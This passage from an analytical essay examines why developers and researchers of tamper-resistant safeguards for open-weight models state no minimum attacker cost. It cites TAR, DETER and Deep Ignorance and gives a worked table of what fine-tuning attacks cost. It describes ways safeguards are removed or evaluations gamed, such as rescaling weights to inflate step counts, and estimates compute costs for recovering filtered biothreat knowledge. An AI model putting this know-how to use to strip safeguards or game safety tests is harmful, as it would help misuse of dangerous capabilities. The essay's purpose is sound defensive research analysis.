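None of these teams explains why it sets no minimum cost for an attack, so every explanation is partly guesswork, though several draw on what researchers and companies have written.

A paper about a new defence has to show that it beats earlier ones. Some researchers thought the problem was intractable when Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR. The team wanted to show that progress was possible and suggested measuring it by the number and strength of the attacks a defence survives. By that measure, surviving 500 fine-tuning steps is a publishable result if earlier methods survived 50, whether or not it would stop a real attacker. This is probably the main reason research papers set no threshold for success.

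The two companies that tested for tampering, by contrast, stated no criteria for their safeguards because they didn't rely on them. A developer who assumes that removing a safeguard takes no resources has no reason to set a minimum for the resources required. Their criteria concerned the model's capabilities instead, and those were vague too. Thinking Machines describes its general rule as choosing "the most open option the evidence supports", but people could easily disagree about what the evidence supports.

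In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines asks whether researchers can develop mitigations that persist under adversarial fine-tuning. The question does not specify how much fine-tuning the mitigations should withstand.

Researchers also lack a common way to measure results. *TamperBench* lists which of six tests of safety and general ability the inventors of four well-known defences used, and no two teams used the same test. Even the same number of steps can mean different amounts of data, since 500 steps covered 4,000 passages for Dahlgren and Muhamed and up to 64,000 examples for the TAR team. These differences make results hard to compare, but they don't explain why a team sets no criterion, since any team could set one in its own units or in dollars.

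Testing is also expensive. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, algorithm and data. Nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Testing against the from-scratch standard would cost almost as much as training the model.

That is a good reason to avoid the from-scratch standard, but not the named-attacker standard. To check a safeguard against an attacker who has $10,000 to spend within three years, testers would need to spend $27,000 on an attack today, assuming only hardware improves. Ten different attacks of that size would cost $270,000. A company that can spend $300 million training a model can afford this, since it is less than 0.1% of the training cost.

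Casper and colleagues write that private developers currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open models. Researchers face a similar problem, because the work is risky and any safeguard they produce will resist only a limited amount of tampering. Developers also gain little from adding a safeguard while people can download an equally capable model without one, and they gain even less from measuring the safeguard precisely.

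### Reasons that remain guesses

Developers may leave the criteria unstated because they don't know what attackers can spend. They can still assume a budget, as OpenAI did when it assumed an attacker with millions of dollars without identifying any such person. The assumption only needs to be explicit, so that readers who expect a richer attacker can draw their own conclusions.

Another reason is that a developer who states a criterion can fail to meet it. TAR's original claim of resistance to 5,000 steps was specific enough that other researchers could test it, and they overturned it. The current claim of "hundreds of steps" is more accurate but also harder to refute, and a claim of resistance to anything short of "extensive" fine-tuning is harder still. A cautious developer could easily decide not to give a number. Existing safeguards would fail most demanding criteria, so stating one would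 often mean admitting failure. This seems a likely motive for companies, though none has said so.

Liability might also be a reason the criteria are left unstated, though Tamirisa and colleagues raise it as a reason to build better safeguards. They write that general tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If malicious people can easily adapt a model to cause critical harm, its developer may have fallen short of that duty.

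Liability may also make developers vague, though this is a further inference. A written criterion could help or hurt a developer in court. If a company states that its safeguard costs at least $27,000 to remove, and somebody removes it for $200, the statement is evidence against the company. The same statement helps to show that the company took reasonable care if the safeguard does meet the criterion. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. Given this uncertainty, a company's lawyers might well advise it to say as little as possible.

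### The case for leaving the bar open

Some of the reasons for not setting a success criterion are good. Researchers can make progress by making safeguards harder to remove step by step, without knowing how hard removal eventually needs to be. The TAR team worked this way, adding new attacks to its tests as it found ones that broke earlier versions of the defence.

An absolute bar could also make a promising method look worthless. Undoing DETER on a model with about a billion weights costs roughly four cents in compute, so it would fail any reasonable bar set in dollars. DETER is interesting because that cost grew quickly with the size of the model, but researchers who accepted only defences that cost $27,000 to undo would have had no reason to study it.

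A threshold set too early may also become a target. Suppose a regulator required safeguards to withstand 10,000 fine-tuning steps. A developer could raise the step count enough to pass by rescaling some of the weights, as Rosati and colleagues did, without removing any knowledge from the model or making it safer.

But leaving the criteria unstated doesn't prevent gaming. Casper and colleagues warn that the current lack of common tampering tests may encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A team that picks its own attacks can choose ones its defence happens to survive. A threshold based on the dollar cost of the cheapest of many attacks would be harder to game than a step count or a test that the developer chose.

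Tse and colleagues reject separate numerical tests for a different reason. They recommend an overall judgment that takes into account where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. By this reasoning, the same biology model could be acceptable where DNA suppliers have to screen their orders and unacceptable where they don't, so no single tampering cost would be right for both places.

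This is a strong argument against setting one pass mark for every model, but it gives researchers little reason to omit the threat model. They can state exactly what the attacker had and what the attack achieved without declaring the result good enough. But when a company publishes a dangerous model and cites a safeguard as a reason, it has decided that the safeguard is strong enough for some purpose, and it should be able to specify that purpose.

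### Image classifiers and pay-TV cards

Research on adversarial examples faced a similar problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Papers on defences normally limit how much the attacker may change the input. For example, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and anyone who fools the model within that limit has refuted the claim that the defence works.

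Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) for stating a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one it is hard to say what would count as breaking the defence. Carlini later worked with Qi and colleagues on the tests that overturned TAR's original claim.

The pixel limit is a convention that doesn't describe a real attacker, who could put a sticker on a road sign instead. Many papers use the same limit, so their results are comparable. But a model can become very good at resisting small pixel changes and remain vulnerable to stickers, which is the problem that defenders of open criteria worry about. On balance the limit has been useful because it exposed many defences that didn't work. Tamper-resistance researchers could likewise adopt a standard budget to compare methods, without treating good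 results as proof of safety.

Hardware security is a closer match because its attackers also own what they attack. USENIX's *Tamper Resistance* summarises a talk on work by Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn about devices such as pay-TV cards. Kuhn pointed out that cryptography usually assumes attackers can't get at the secret keys, whereas a pay-TV customer has the hardware at home. He divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. These classes don't specify dollar budgets, but a manufacturer can use them to state which attackers a card should stop.

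### Official frameworks

Official guidance on open-weight models doesn't appear to supply the missing criteria. Tse and colleagues state that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to these models. By their summary, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They mention no attacker budget, and a duty to test adversarially could by itself cover a $3 attack or a $3 million one.

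China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has also published a safety framework. Tse and colleagues report that it calls on developers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, inform users of risks and specify prohibited uses. These measures govern what people may do with a model, but they don't specify how many resources an attacker should need to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues' own framework includes four attacker types, also without budgets.

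Numbers are also lacking in AI risk management more broadly. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". RAND defines classes of attackers partly by their staff, time and money, which shows that more precision is possible, although these classes describe people who steal secret weights.

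### A statement for one real safeguard

The strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* is a good candidate for a full statement, because O'Brien and colleagues documented their tests unusually well. The table covers the attack in which they fine-tuned the model on biology papers. Entries marked "calculated" are estimates from their figures.

| Entry | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens of pretraining | Reported |
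| Safeguard | Removal of documents with two or more biothreat terms before pretraining | Reported |
| Named attacker | None | Unknown |
| Attack family | Fine-tuning, either low-rank or on all the weights | Reported |
| Compute for the attack | 305 million tokens, about 34 chip-hours, or $102 at $3 per chip-hour | Calculated |
| Compute to find good settings | No figure | Unknown |
| Data | About 24,000 biology papers from the collection behind the WMDP questions | Reported |
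| Cost of equivalent data for a real attacker | Perhaps tens of thousands of dollars | Rough estimate |
| Expertise | Ordinary fine-tuning, not adapted to the defence | Inferred from the tests |
| Capability to recover | The unfiltered model's score on 868 biology questions | Reported |
| Result | The attack fell short | Reported |
| Compute for full recovery | Perhaps up to $3,800 for someone who has all the removed documents | Calculated, untested |
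| General ability the attacker must keep | No limit in the test of success | Unknown |
| Required tampering cost | None | Unknown |
| Time horizon | None | Unknown |

The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that fine-tuning this model on about 24,000 biology papers, for about $100 of compute, did not raise its biology score to that of an unfiltered model. This claim is more informative than calling the model tamper-resistant, but it doesn't cover some attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. For example, no defence withstood fine-tuning the model and then giving it the relevant abstract in the prompt.

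Experiments could fill some of the gaps fairly cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues could continue the attack until the filtered model catches up, as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models. This would replace the $3,800 estimate with a measurement. They could also record the compute spent on finding good settings and test the model's general ability at the end.

Somebody has to choose the attacker, the required cost and the time horizon, because experiments can't determine them, and the choice affects whether the safeguard passes. If the attacker has $10,000 and already possesses the removed documents, the estimate of $3,800 suggests that the safeguard fails on the first day. If the attacker has to pay $20,000 for data, the safeguard holds at first. Under the alternative-model standard, it passes but protects nothing, because O'Brien and colleagues also published the unfiltered model,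 which anyone can download instead.
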